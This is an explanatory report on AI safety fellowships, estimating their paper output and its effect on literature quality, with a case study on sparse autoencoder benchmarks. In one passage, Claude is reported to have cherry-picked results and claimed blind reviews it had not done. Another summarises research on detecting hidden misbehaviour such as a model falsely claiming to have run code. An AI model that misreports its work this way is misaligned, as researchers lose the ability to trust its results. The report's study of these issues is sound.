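# The volume of papers from AI safety fellowships and its effect on the quality of the literature

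## Safety fellowships and the question of volume

An AI safety fellowship is a fixed-term programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors to research how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A typical round lasts three or four months. The participants in a round are called a cohort, and many of them have no previous research experience in the field. At most programmes, the organisers hope participants will leave with a paper.

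As the fellowships have grown, people in the field have come to disagree about how the volume of papers affects the literature. Critics worry that the programmes produce narrow tests of AI models and small variations on known methods faster than anyone can review, repeat or build on them. Defenders reply that a few results account for most of the value of research, that nobody can predict which ones, and that more attempts therefore produce more of them.

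Three of the best-known programmes differ in form. MATS (once ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, now Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) runs full-time for 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley and London, and some fellows stay on for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is remote and part-time, with projects that take 5 to 20 hours a week for three months. The AI company Anthropic runs the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which fellows spend four months on questions that the company's researchers pitch to them.

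### One fellow, from application to preprint

Boyd Kane joined MATS in January 2026 without a PhD or formal research experience, and had never worked with a GPU, the kind of processor used to train and run AI models. Kane's *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* (2026) is a frank account of the next three months.

*My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), by a fellow from a later cohort, describes the admission stage more fully. The applicant first submitted a CV, two essays and the names of references. A week later, the applicant had to take a coding test and a test of research judgement built around a fictional scenario, and write essays for individual "streams", each of which is a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda. The applicant wrote about 4,500 words for nine streams. Eight rejected the applicant, and the ninth, OpenAI's safety team, made an offer after a 25-minute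 interview. The whole process took the applicant 35 to 40 hours. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), by another applicant, puts the winter 2026 acceptance rate at about 8% for MATS (by hearsay) and 18% for SPAR, where people apply to a particular project.

Next, fellows need a project. MATS says that in its largest stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations pitch ideas at the start. Fellows get about a week to try some out and state their preferences, and have an assigned project from the second week. The mentors of Kane's team, Alex Turner (then at Google DeepMind) and Alex Cloud (Anthropic), instead encouraged fellows to spend about five of the twelve weeks on small exploratory experiments. Kane's impression was that most teams allow two weeks at most.

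After that, Kane and a teammate, Jo Jiao, met the mentors each Thursday and had just under an hour to show their results and plan the next round. The mentors had full-time jobs elsewhere, so much of their other supervision came in occasional messages. MATS budgeted $1,000 of computing per fellow per week, and the pair asked for $3,000 more. Kane learned to run 32 GPUs for half an hour instead of 2 GPUs overnight, and used Anthropic's Claude for all the coding. Claude wrote working code very quickly, but it also cherry-picked results and reported blind reviews it had not properly done. When Kane tried to run four serious experiments at once, all four had critical logical flaws, because one person could not keep them all in mind well enough to supervise the AI.

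MATS sets two milestones, a project proposal or research plan and then a poster at a closing symposium. Kane and Jiao gave a talk at their symposium on 28 March, and according to MATS (2026), all 87 fellows in the cohort contributed to the poster session. A poster is still some way from a paper, and in *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, fellows reported that after the main programme, then ten weeks long, they had only just built up momentum and were far from publishable results. Many said the extension was the only place where they produced work that others could readily assess. Kane also took the extension, and submitted a paper with Jiao to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

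*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), in the version posted in November, deals with models that misbehave only in circumstances an auditor would not think to test. The method trains a model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour while updating only a small random fraction of its trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more readily than one that does not. One test used an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. When training updated only 5% of the trainable parameters, it brought out that behaviour at 0.64 of the level that unrestricted training reached. For two control behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0.00. The test relies on a catalogue of odd model behaviour from July 2026,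 so the team kept adding to the paper for months after the fellowship's main phase.

Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish how often the method raises false alarms or misses a real problem, and that they did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. They also cite earlier work from 2024, in which Joshua Clymer and colleagues finetuned models on misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions and treated the speed of learning as a warning sign. Kane and colleagues used open-ended answers and more models, and found that the fraction of trained parameters matters a great deal. A critic could call this an incremental variant, a paper that changes one part of a known method or test and reports the difference, though an auditor might consider it a new tool.

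A preprint is a paper posted publicly before, or without, peer review. This one falls in between, since its acknowledgments thank three anonymous reviewers and an area chair (the person who weighs the reviews) but name no conference. Other projects go first to a workshop, a smaller specialist meeting that runs alongside a conference. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which came out of another programme, LASR Labs, cites a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML conference co-authored by Arya Jakkli, who spoke at the same symposium as Kane. Many safety researchers see little reason to wait for either kind of venue. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences mean a delay of about three months, which he compared to three years in any other field.

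### Why the goal is a paper

When Anthropic announced its pilot programme in 2024, it wanted every fellow to finish with a first-authored or co-first-authored paper. In a more recent job advert, Anthropic asks for a "public output" and gives a paper submission as the example. SPAR tells applicants that most of its projects lead to published papers or preprints (*Research program for AI risks*).

Fellows' job prospects explain much of this. Kane thought that a good reference from a mentor and a good paper were almost certainly more likely to get a fellow hired than most casual interactions, and advised most newcomers to the field not to apply for jobs during the main programme. SPAR likewise presents the finished work as a signal for future opportunities, for mentors as well as mentees. An employer who has never met a fellow can still read the paper. A fellow who thinks carefully for three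 months and discovers that a question was badly posed might do more for the field, but has much less to show an employer.

Papers also serve a scientific purpose, because strangers can check written methods and numbers in a way they can't check a conversation at a fellowship dinner. The argument over volume is partly about how often strangers check them.

### Papers written and papers checked

Suppose the field publishes *p* papers a year and can properly check *r* of them, where a proper check means that someone other than the authors reruns the work or reads the paper closely enough to catch a serious mistake. As long as *p* is larger than *r*, the number of unchecked papers grows by *p* − *r* every year.

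In an invented example where *p* = 300 and *r* = 200, the backlog of unchecked papers grows by 100 a year. If new fellowships add 100 papers a year and *r* stays the same, output rises by a third, but the backlog grows twice as fast, by 200 a year. When the two rates start close together, a modest rise in output can make a large difference to the backlog.

The formula leaves out several factors. Some papers hardly need checking, such as a narrow test of a model that nobody uses any more. Checkers also choose what to look at, and if they get to the important papers first, a large unchecked remainder does less harm than its size suggests. Other omitted factors make the problem worse. Experienced researchers both mentor fellows and review papers, so a larger cohort can raise *p* and lower *r*. Computing is probably easier to find for a check than someone who knows the subject well enough to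 say whether the experiments support the claim. Kane and colleagues put their reported experiments at about 541 GPU-hours, which is not much by the standards of the field.

### Four meanings of quality

People who argue about the quality of the literature often mean different things by "quality". They may mean the average quality of a paper, or the share of papers that anyone outside the original team has checked. A reader with limited time may care more about how easy it is to find the good papers. Someone who wants the field to make progress may care only about how good the best results are.

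Adding papers can move these measures in different directions. Suppose the 300 papers in the invented field average 5 on a quality scale of 0 to 10, and 1 in 100 is outstanding. The 100 extra papers, written by beginners, average 4, and 1 in 200 is outstanding. The field can still check 200 papers a year, and a diligent reader still has time to read 30.

| | 300 papers | 400 papers |
|---|---|---|
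| Average quality | 5.0 | 4.75 |
| Share checked | 67% | 50% |
| Share that one reader can get through | 10% | 7.5% |
| Expected outstanding results | 3 | 3.5 |

The first three rows get worse and the last one improves. The average falls on the assumption that beginners write weaker papers, and would rise if they wrote better ones. The last row is more robust, because adding papers cannot make the best existing paper worse. It can still fall if the extra papers displace better work, for example when a mentor who would have produced an outstanding result spends the year supervising instead. The third and fourth rows also interact, because an outstanding paper that nobody finds counts towards the total but does no good.

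### The two claims

The critics' case starts from the calendar. A fellow with twelve weeks and a career to launch has every reason to pick a question that is sure to yield something publishable, and incremental variants and narrow evaluations (tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do) fit that description well. Braun, in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that job and funding incentives work against ambition across the whole field. Braun's example of incremental work was research that applies sparse autoencoders to a new problem or slightly improves them. (A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each has a readable meaning.)

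Duplication makes this worse. Transformer reported complaints from researchers in natural language processing, an older neighbouring field, that newcomers to interpretability ignore the mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. Kane avoided duplicating work on two ideas only because other fellows mentioned over dinner that someone was already pursuing them, and a researcher without those contacts might well have written both papers.

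On this view, the harm comes from the total number of papers, since any single one does little damage. Only a small group of people could judge these papers, and each new one takes some of their attention. As they have less attention for each paper, errors survive and later work builds on them. Good papers suffer too, because readers who cannot tell them from the rest will discount everything or rely on the names of famous mentors. Even surveys meant to help with this become hard to use. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a guide to the field's research agendas, describes itself as "still too long to read".

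Defenders argue that the literature should be judged by its best papers rather than its average one, because nobody reads papers at random, and that fellowships have produced some of the best. MATS credits its summer 2024 cohort with contributions to a paper on AI debate that won a best paper award at ICML. Fellows in Anthropic's programme worked on what they call subliminal learning. In their experiment, a model with a preference for owls generates sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers develops the same preference, provided that both started from the same base model. Misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way, even through heavily filtered data. A committee told to fund only the most promising tenth of proposals might well have rejected a project about owls and number sequences. If so, cutting the number of projects would eliminate some of the field's best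 results along with the forgettable ones.

Defenders also think beginners should do narrow projects. One person who replied to Braun said that the median safety researcher is probably new to the field, and perhaps new to research, and so should not be much more ambitious. Another valued narrow questions because a fellow finds out quickly whether an idea has failed. Braun agreed that new researchers should do such work, as long as they know they are doing it and why.

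Fellowships also produce researchers, which a count of papers doesn't measure. More than 35% of past Anthropic fellows went on to work full-time on safety at the company, and others took safety jobs elsewhere. Some will review papers, replicate results and mentor, so a cohort that adds to *p* this year may add to *r* a few years later.

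## How many papers the fellowships produce

Fellowship papers can overwhelm the literature only if they make up a sizeable share of it. The programmes publish figures on their fellows, projects and papers, and several researchers have counted the papers in the safety literature as a whole. Estimating the fellowships' share still takes some guesswork, because the programmes count people or projects more often than papers, and the researchers disagree about what a safety paper is.

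### The size of the programmes

SPAR has grown fastest. The schedule for its spring 2025 closing event lists 43 projects (SPAR, 2025). For spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130, about 50% more than in autumn 2025, which puts the autumn round at roughly 87. The number of projects probably grew a little less than threefold over the year, because the 43 had reached the end of a round, while the 130 had not yet started and some may never have found mentees or may have been abandoned. SPAR says it did not lower its bar for mentors to expand, though it did widen its scope, and 11 of the new projects were on biosecurity.

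For SPAR, the number of projects is a better guide to the number of papers than the number of people. In spring 2025, one project had a single mentee and another had 24.

MATS grew from about 80 fellows and 40 mentors in winter 2025 to 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, its largest cohort so far. It is also moving to three fellowships a year, and ran its first autumn cohort in 2026. Applicants and mentors are both plentiful. About 2,200 people applied for the 120 places in summer 2026. In winter 2025, 87 people offered to mentor and asked for 223 fellows in total, nearly three times as many as MATS admitted.

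Anthropic also runs several cohorts a year, including two due to start in May and July 2026. In its advert for those two, Anthropic wrote that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. A later version of the text, in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, gives that figure for "one of our earlier cohorts". Newer fellows may not have had time to publish, but it is safest to apply the figure to just one earlier cohort.

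Other programmes are smaller or less technical. In 2025, public profiles showed 118 alumni of GovAI's governance fellowships, 84 of ERA's and 67 of Pivotal's, against 218 for MATS. These counts are incomplete, since MATS had trained about twice as many people as the 218 counted. Adding the counts together would also include some people more than once, because about a fifth of the alumni of nine such programmes had done more than one fellowship.

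### Papers per fellow

The most detailed figures come from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, which matches a tracker of alumni publications with application records. MATS ran two cohorts a year, with the main phase of cohort 5 in winter 2024 and that of cohort 9 in winter 2026.

| Cohort | Fellows | With at least one paper | Median papers per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
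| 5.0 | 26 | 14 (54%) | 1 |
| 5.1 | 25 | 19 (76%) | 1 |
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 (62%) | 1 |
| 6.1 | 33 | 31 (94%) | 3 |
| 7.0 | 27 | 19 (70%) | 2 |
| 7.1 | 46 | 37 (80%) | 2 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 (48%) | 0 |
| 8.1 | 75 | 47 (63%) | 1 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 12 (14%) | 0 |

The rows ending in .1 almost certainly cover the fellows who stayed for the extension. For example, rows 7.0 and 7.1 add up to 73 people, close to the 80 or so who started in winter 2025. In every pair of rows, the extension fellows published more often, as expected, since they had more months to work and MATS had picked them for their promise.

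Across cohorts 5 to 7, 73% of fellows had a paper, compared with 59% in cohort 8 and 14% in cohort 9. According to MATS, the earlier fellows had had about two years to publish and cohort 9 about six months, so the lower figures don't show a decline. Six months seems too high an estimate, because cohort 9 had finished its main phase only six weeks before the date on the analysis.

An alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 supports this explanation. Of the 33 respondents from cohort 8, 12 (36%) told MATS that they had a publication. By May 2026, the tracker listed papers for 59% of that cohort. Since successful alumni are more likely to answer the survey, the true share in 2025 was probably below 36%, and the rise since then was probably steeper than these figures show.

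The front page of MATS (2026), dated 10 May, names no author, but the text uses "I" and draws on mentor evaluations and application files that only an insider could have. A remark that a data problem was "saved to project memory" suggests that an AI agent did at least some of the work. The table covers 382 of the tracker's 584 entries, and the number of published fellows in cohort 9 is given as 12 in one place and 13 in another. None of this changes the overall pattern, but the analysis reads more like an internal working document than an audited report.

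The percentages are also weak evidence of what MATS caused. The tracker includes papers that fellows publish after the programme, so an older cohort's figure can include work its members did in later jobs. Some fellows would also have published without MATS. For cohorts 8 and 9, the score for an applicant's earlier publications was the feature that best predicted whether the fellow would publish again.

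For the literature, what matters is the number of separate papers, and that is much lower than the table implies. Kane and Jiao each count as a fellow with a paper, but they wrote the same one. MATS's running totals avoid this double counting:

- In its call for the summer 2026 cohort, MATS reported more than 150 papers from 446 fellows.
- On 3 June 2026, Dhan (2026), in *Apply by Jun. 7*, a notice from a member of MATS's staff, gave more than 200 papers and more than 500 researchers.
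- In late November 2026, MATS gave more than 215 publications over four years.

These are rounded minimums that MATS updates irregularly, so the differences between them are a poor guide to its current pace. They still give a usable ratio of 0.3 to 0.4 papers per fellow. Anthropic's figures give a similar ratio of 0.4 if 80% of fellows produce papers and two fellows lead each project, as in the three past projects listed in its advert.

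### Counting safety papers

The number of safety papers depends heavily on the definition. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) counted 34 in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025 in the main tracks of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Silva used a language model to sort papers into four classes by title and abstract, then used a second pass to keep only those in which safety was at least one of the main goals. Silva defined safety as making highly capable systems understandable, aligned or secure to prevent misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. Work on social bias and privacy mostly went into a separate ethics class, and work on the reliability of narrow systems into another.

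*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) used a keyword search to count safety papers, and found about 600 in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025. The search terms included general words for harm and risk, as well as words for toxicity, fairness, factual accuracy, cybersecurity and mental health, so a paper on fake news or hate speech can count as safety. Because there were too many results to check by hand, Chalkidis and Søgaard chose more specific terms to keep out false matches.

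A third count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers only NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main machine learning conferences. It uses a narrow definition and a language model, much as Silva did.

| Count | Conferences | Definition of safety | Earlier figure | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Three | Narrow | 48 (2022) | 744 |
| Silva | Ten | Narrow | 34 (2020) | 1,282 |
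| Chalkidis and Søgaard | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language conferences | Broad | About 600 (2022) | Over 2,000 |

The definition affects the growth rate as well as the total. Between 2022 and 2025 the literature grew a little over threefold on the broad definition and about fifteenfold on the narrow one. The broad count started high because it includes fairness and factual accuracy, which were already busy topics in 2022. Work on the dangers of highly capable models, which the narrow definition covers, hardly existed at these conferences then.

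Silva also classified 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety in an earlier study. In a first pass, Silva put only 27% of them under safety, with another 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning.

All three counts miss much of the fellowships' work because they leave out workshop papers, blog posts and preprints that never reached a conference. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* credits MATS with leading 48 papers at the three conferences from 2019 to 2026, roughly a quarter of the programme's output. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* tries to cover more. Its author started with about 350 known papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude pick out and summarise those clearly about safety. The database holds close to 4,000 papers, but it misses most blog posts and leans towards the topics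 of the original 350.

### The fellowships' share

The conference data put rough limits on the fellowships' share of safety papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* checked each safety paper's affiliations and acknowledgments against a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders. In 2026, 150 of 954 papers (16%) had a connection to at least one of them. The paper estimates that this check missed about a tenth of the connections, which would raise the figure to about 17%. This is an upper limit for the fellowships because it also includes papers from Google DeepMind and from university groups with safety grants, though it is slightly uncertain because the list might omit a small programme. The lower limit is 2%, the share of safety papers at these conferences since 2019 that MATS alone led.

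A second estimate can include preprints and workshop papers. It takes 2025 as its year and needs more assumptions:

- **MATS** had about 176 fellows, 80 in winter and 96 in the summer cohort according to the tracker. The low case uses 0.34 papers per fellow, from the oldest running total, and the middle case 0.4. The high case assumes that three-quarters of fellows publish one paper each and never share one.
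- **SPAR** ran about 130 projects over its two rounds. It says most projects lead to papers or preprints, and the three cases are a third, 60% and all of them.
- **Anthropic** had somewhere between 30 and 100 fellows, which is a guess, at 0.4 papers each.
- **Other programmes** together produced between 20 and 100 papers, also a guess.
- **The whole literature** was larger than the 1,282 papers in Silva's count. The database of almost 4,000 papers is 1.8 times the size of Silva's total for 2020 to 2025, and the same ratio gives about 2,350 papers for 2025. If the whole field resembled MATS, with four papers for every one at a main conference, the figure would be about 5,100.

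| | Low share | Middle | High share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS papers | 60 | 70 | 132 |
| SPAR papers | 43 | 78 | 130 |
| Anthropic Fellows papers | 12 | 24 | 40 |
| Papers from other programmes | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| All fellowship papers | 135 | 222 | 402 |
| All safety papers | 5,100 | 3,500 | 2,350 |
| Fellowships' share | 3% | 6% | 17% |

Either end of the range would require every assumption to err in the same direction, so the truth is probably nearer the middle. Even the middle figure is a little high because of several simplifications. Fellows often publish the year after they start, so the papers of 2025 came partly from the smaller cohorts of 2024. Many of SPAR's projects concern policy and would not appear in a count of technical papers. Two programmes may also claim the same paper. The share would fall further under Chalkidis and Søgaard's broad definition. However, the estimate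 excludes everything that former fellows write in later jobs.

The share for 2026 may be somewhat higher. MATS took in 207 fellows before its autumn cohort started, and SPAR offered as many projects in the spring as in all of 2025. But the rest of the literature is growing quickly too. ICML and ICLR accepted 999 safety papers in 2026, already more than ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS together accepted in 2025.

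### Cohorts or universities

At the three conferences, the share of safety papers connected to a safety organisation or funder on the list fell from about a third in 2019 to 2025 to a sixth in 2026. If fellowships and other safety organisations were driving the growth, that share should have risen. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* describes it as "slightly shrinking", which understates the fall.

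The fellowships also account for little of the increase in safety papers. The three conferences accepted 370 safety papers in 2024 and 999 in 2026, a rise of 629 even without NeurIPS. Safety organisations and their grantees published about 150 of the 2026 papers, which would account for only about a quarter of the rise even if they had published none in 2024. They did publish in 2024, so their actual share of the rise is smaller, and the fellowships' share is smaller still.

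Most of the remaining papers probably come from universities, although some come from companies that are not on the list. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* says that the vast majority of papers come from people "playing the university/academic game", and that most of these papers have little substance. This is one newcomer's impression after a month in the field, and nobody has checked it against the authors' affiliations. If it is even roughly right, most of the forgettable papers would still be written if every fellowship closed.

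The cohorts still seem large to people in the field, partly because its dedicated workforce is small. By one count, safety organisations had about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. The count misses many academics who work on safety outside these organisations, so it is a better measure of the community around the fellowships than of everyone who writes safety papers. A MATS cohort of 120 is equivalent to a fifth of those 600 researchers, and its 100 mentors to a sixth, though some of them work on policy.

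Fellowship papers also cluster in topics that universities have barely studied. Among the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences since 2019, only 9 were about control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned) and only 5 about model organisms (models that researchers train to have a flaw so they can study it). Anthropic lists both among the research areas for its fellows, and SPAR's spring 2026 round had about 58 projects on alignment, evaluations and control. A single round could plausibly produce more papers on control than these conferences have accepted in eight years. The critics' complaint about volume is therefore weak for the safety literature as a whole, but it could well be true of a few young subfields where fellows write a large share of the papers.

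### AI agents and output per fellow

These estimates assume that fellows keep publishing at their past rate, but AI agents might change that rate. Agents speed up parts of the work. The researcher who built the 4,000-paper database finished it and a second project, on removing political bias from a Chinese model, within a month of entering the field. But one person can supervise only a limited amount of an agent's work at once, as Kane's four flawed experiments showed.

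The publication figures show no jump so far, though they are crude. In the 2025 survey, 22 of 30 respondents from cohort 7 (73%) reported a publication six to nine months after their programme began. Cohort 8 had better AI tools and had started almost a year before May 2026, yet by then the tracker had papers for only 59% of its members. The survey overstates cohort 7's publication rate, so the two cohorts may have published at much the same rate. Cohort 9 is too recent to judge.

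MATS raised its computing budget per fellow from $12,000 for summer 2026 to $24,000 for winter 2027. The increase pays for more experiments, which could make each paper more thorough without adding to the number of papers.

The number of papers could also rise if fellows stop writing them together. In mathematics, single-author papers have become much more common since AI agents spread, which suggests that some people now work without a collaborator. If fellows who work in pairs, like Kane and Jiao, each worked alone with an agent, the programmes could produce twice as many papers even if each paper took just as long. At one paper per fellow, MATS's first two cohorts of 2026 would write about as many papers as the programme has produced in four years. However, university researchers have the same agents, so the fellowships could double their output without increasing their share of the literature.

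## Sparse autoencoder variants and how they are compared

Braun complained about incremental work and gave the example of research that slightly improves sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SAE variants are a good test of the critics' case because researchers have compared many proposed versions of the same small network using a shared set of scores, and in 2026 one of those researchers checked how reliable the scores are.

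### How an SAE works

Each layer of a language model turns every word of the input into a list of numbers, called activations. The list has 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in much of this research. People can rarely interpret a single entry. The usual explanation is that the model has more concepts than entries, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many entries.

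An SAE tries to recover those patterns. Its encoder turns the activations *x* into a much longer list *h*, with perhaps 32,768 features, and its decoder uses *h* to rebuild the original activations. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form, which in slightly simpler notation is:

*h* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dh* + *c*

Here *E* and *D* are matrices of learned weights, *b* and *c* are learned offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of *D* holds the pattern for one feature, and the matching entry of *h* gives the strength of that feature in the current input. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

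*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active features, weighted by *λ*. A larger *λ* leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Most researchers aim for between 20 and 200 active features per word.

Without the sparsity penalty, an SAE can copy its input almost perfectly, but with thousands of active features that nobody can interpret. At the other extreme, Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct everything with one active feature at a time, and researchers would still learn nothing from it. Researchers want features that match the model's concepts, but nobody has a list of those concepts to check against, so they rely on proxy metrics.

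### What a variant changes

The penalty removes features that should not be active, but it also shrinks those that should be, and several variants address this side effect. Suppose a concept is present at strength 1 and a single feature represents it with activation *h*. Training then minimises (1 − *h*)² + *λh*, and the minimum is at *h* = 1 − *λ*/2. If *λ* is 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) presents a variant designed to avoid side effects of this kind.

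SAEBench compares seven types. The dates below come from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*

| Type | First published | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | October 2023, updated April 2024 | Uses the formulas above |
| Gated | May 2024 | Decides whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is |
| TopK | June 2024 | Keeps the *k* strongest features and sets the rest to zero |
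| BatchTopK | July 2024 | Keeps *k* features per input on average, so some inputs can use more than others |
| JumpReLU | July 2024 | Gives each feature its own threshold and sets it to zero below that |
| P-annealing | July 2024 | Changes the penalty during training until it comes close to counting active features |
| Matryoshka | December 2024 | Nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones |

Matryoshka SAEs address a different problem, which Karvonen and colleagues call absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so when a "pig" feature is active, an SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by leaving its "mammal" feature inactive. The "mammal" feature may then come to represent "mammals except pigs", which is sparser but harder to understand. For example, a Matryoshka SAE might be trained to reconstruct its input with only the first 2,048 features, with the first 8,192, and with all 32,768. The smallest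 dictionary has too few features to represent every animal, which favors general concepts such as "mammal".

Changes like these suit a short project. The new idea often fits in one formula, and the training code, the data and the older variants to compare it with are all public. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained an SAE on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) in about three hours on one H100, a high-end GPU. Running all of SAEBench takes another 110 minutes per SAE on a much cheaper GPU. A fellow could train four variants three times each and score them all in under 60 hours of computing. Almost any result can be graphed, and with seven variants and eight metrics, at least one score will probably improve.

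Karvonen and colleagues list ten proposed improvements to the original design, all from 2024. Counting the ReLU update, six of the dates that Kantamneni and colleagues give fall between 26 April and 31 July of that year, a period about the length of one fellowship.

Fellows did not start the practice of publishing small SAE variants, and any criticism of it also applies to the leading AI companies. Both versions of the ReLU SAE came from Anthropic, TopK came from OpenAI, and Gated and JumpReLU came from Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who mentors a MATS stream, co-wrote the work on BatchTopK and Matryoshka.

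Fellows have continued to produce sparse autoencoder (SAE) variants. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes "turn-averaged" SAEs from the company's Fellows Program. The team asks readers to treat such posts like preliminary experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting, which seems a sensible way to publish a variant.

### A shared benchmark

Until 2025, most papers on new variants compared SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. A common score is loss recovered. To calculate it, researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure the model's loss, which is its error in predicting the next word. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 when researchers set the activations to zero, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction. The SAE has then recovered (10.0 − 2.4)/(10.0 − 2.0), or 95%, of the loss.

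SAEBench, a project done at MATS, put that score alongside seven others.

| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well with the reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Whether an AI model can describe a feature well enough to predict when it is active |
| Sparse probing | Whether a handful of features is enough to recognise a concept, such as the language of a text |
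| Absorption | How often specific features take over from a general one |
| RAVEL | Whether editing features can move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous biology knowledge and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few features corrects a biased classifier, such as one that uses gender to guess a profession |
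| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the features for one profession harms the recognition of that profession alone |

SCR and TPP depend on how many features the tester removes, so "TPP top-50" means the TPP score after removing 50.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of the seven types, in three sizes and at a wide range of sparsities, on the same data in the same order. At the usual sparsities, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics, though they reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. P-annealing SAEs did better than Gated SAEs on absorption but worse on loss recovered. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that gains on the older proxy metrics do not reliably carry over to practical performance. Much of the competition in 2024 had therefore been over reconstruction, on which the most promising type did worse than its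 rivals.

The practical tests are also proxy metrics. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR, for example, disappeared on a smaller model, Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker grasp of the concepts in the test, but the ranking could also depend on the model.

### The audit of May 2026

Chanin helped build SAEBench and later received MATS support to audit it. The audit covers five of the original metrics and a newer version of sparse probing called sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5. It leaves out absorption, Chanin's own contribution to SAEBench, because that metric diagnoses one particular failure and does not measure overall quality. That is a fair reason, but it means absorption has not gone through the same checks.

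Chanin measured reseed noise by testing one widely used SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only the random seed of the test. The last column gives the smallest statistically reliable difference between two single scores.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL (disentanglement) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
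| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

Most of the metrics are steady. TPP is the least steady, since the standard deviation of TPP top-50 is almost a quarter of the score.

A metric can give steady scores and still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also tested the metrics on synthetic data. Each set of activations in this data is the sum of a few of 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, ranked them by how closely their features matched the known ones, and checked whether the metrics ranked them in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

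Sparse probing with 16 features tracked SAE quality fairly well, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 depending on the kind of concept. TPP top-10 had essentially no correlation with quality (−0.03). The correlation for SCR fell from 0.65 when Chanin removed 10 features to −0.64 for 500, where better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Even with 10 features removed, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin had built from the known features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On altered versions of the synthetic data, the correlation for SCR ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, but Chanin trained only five SAEs on each version, so much of that range could be due to chance.

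Chanin then followed two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens each, with 28 checkpoints along the way. A measure of quality should generally rise as an SAE learns, but TPP fell during training for all four SAEs whenever Chanin removed 50 or more features. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at the standard setting of 10 features.

The test most like a typical variant paper compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting. Chanin trained each one three times with different seeds and computed 34 scores, counting each setting of a metric separately. The choice of variant explained more than a fifth of the variation in only seven scores. Pure noise reached that level in fewer than 1 in 1,000 simulations. The other 27 scores could not reliably separate the variants.

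Two of the seven scores came from sae-probes and one from RAVEL. The other four were basic training statistics, and three of those measured reconstruction in nearly the same way. SAEBench had already found that reconstruction was a poor guide to practical performance, so someone fine-tuning a variant gets the clearest feedback from the scores least related to practical performance.

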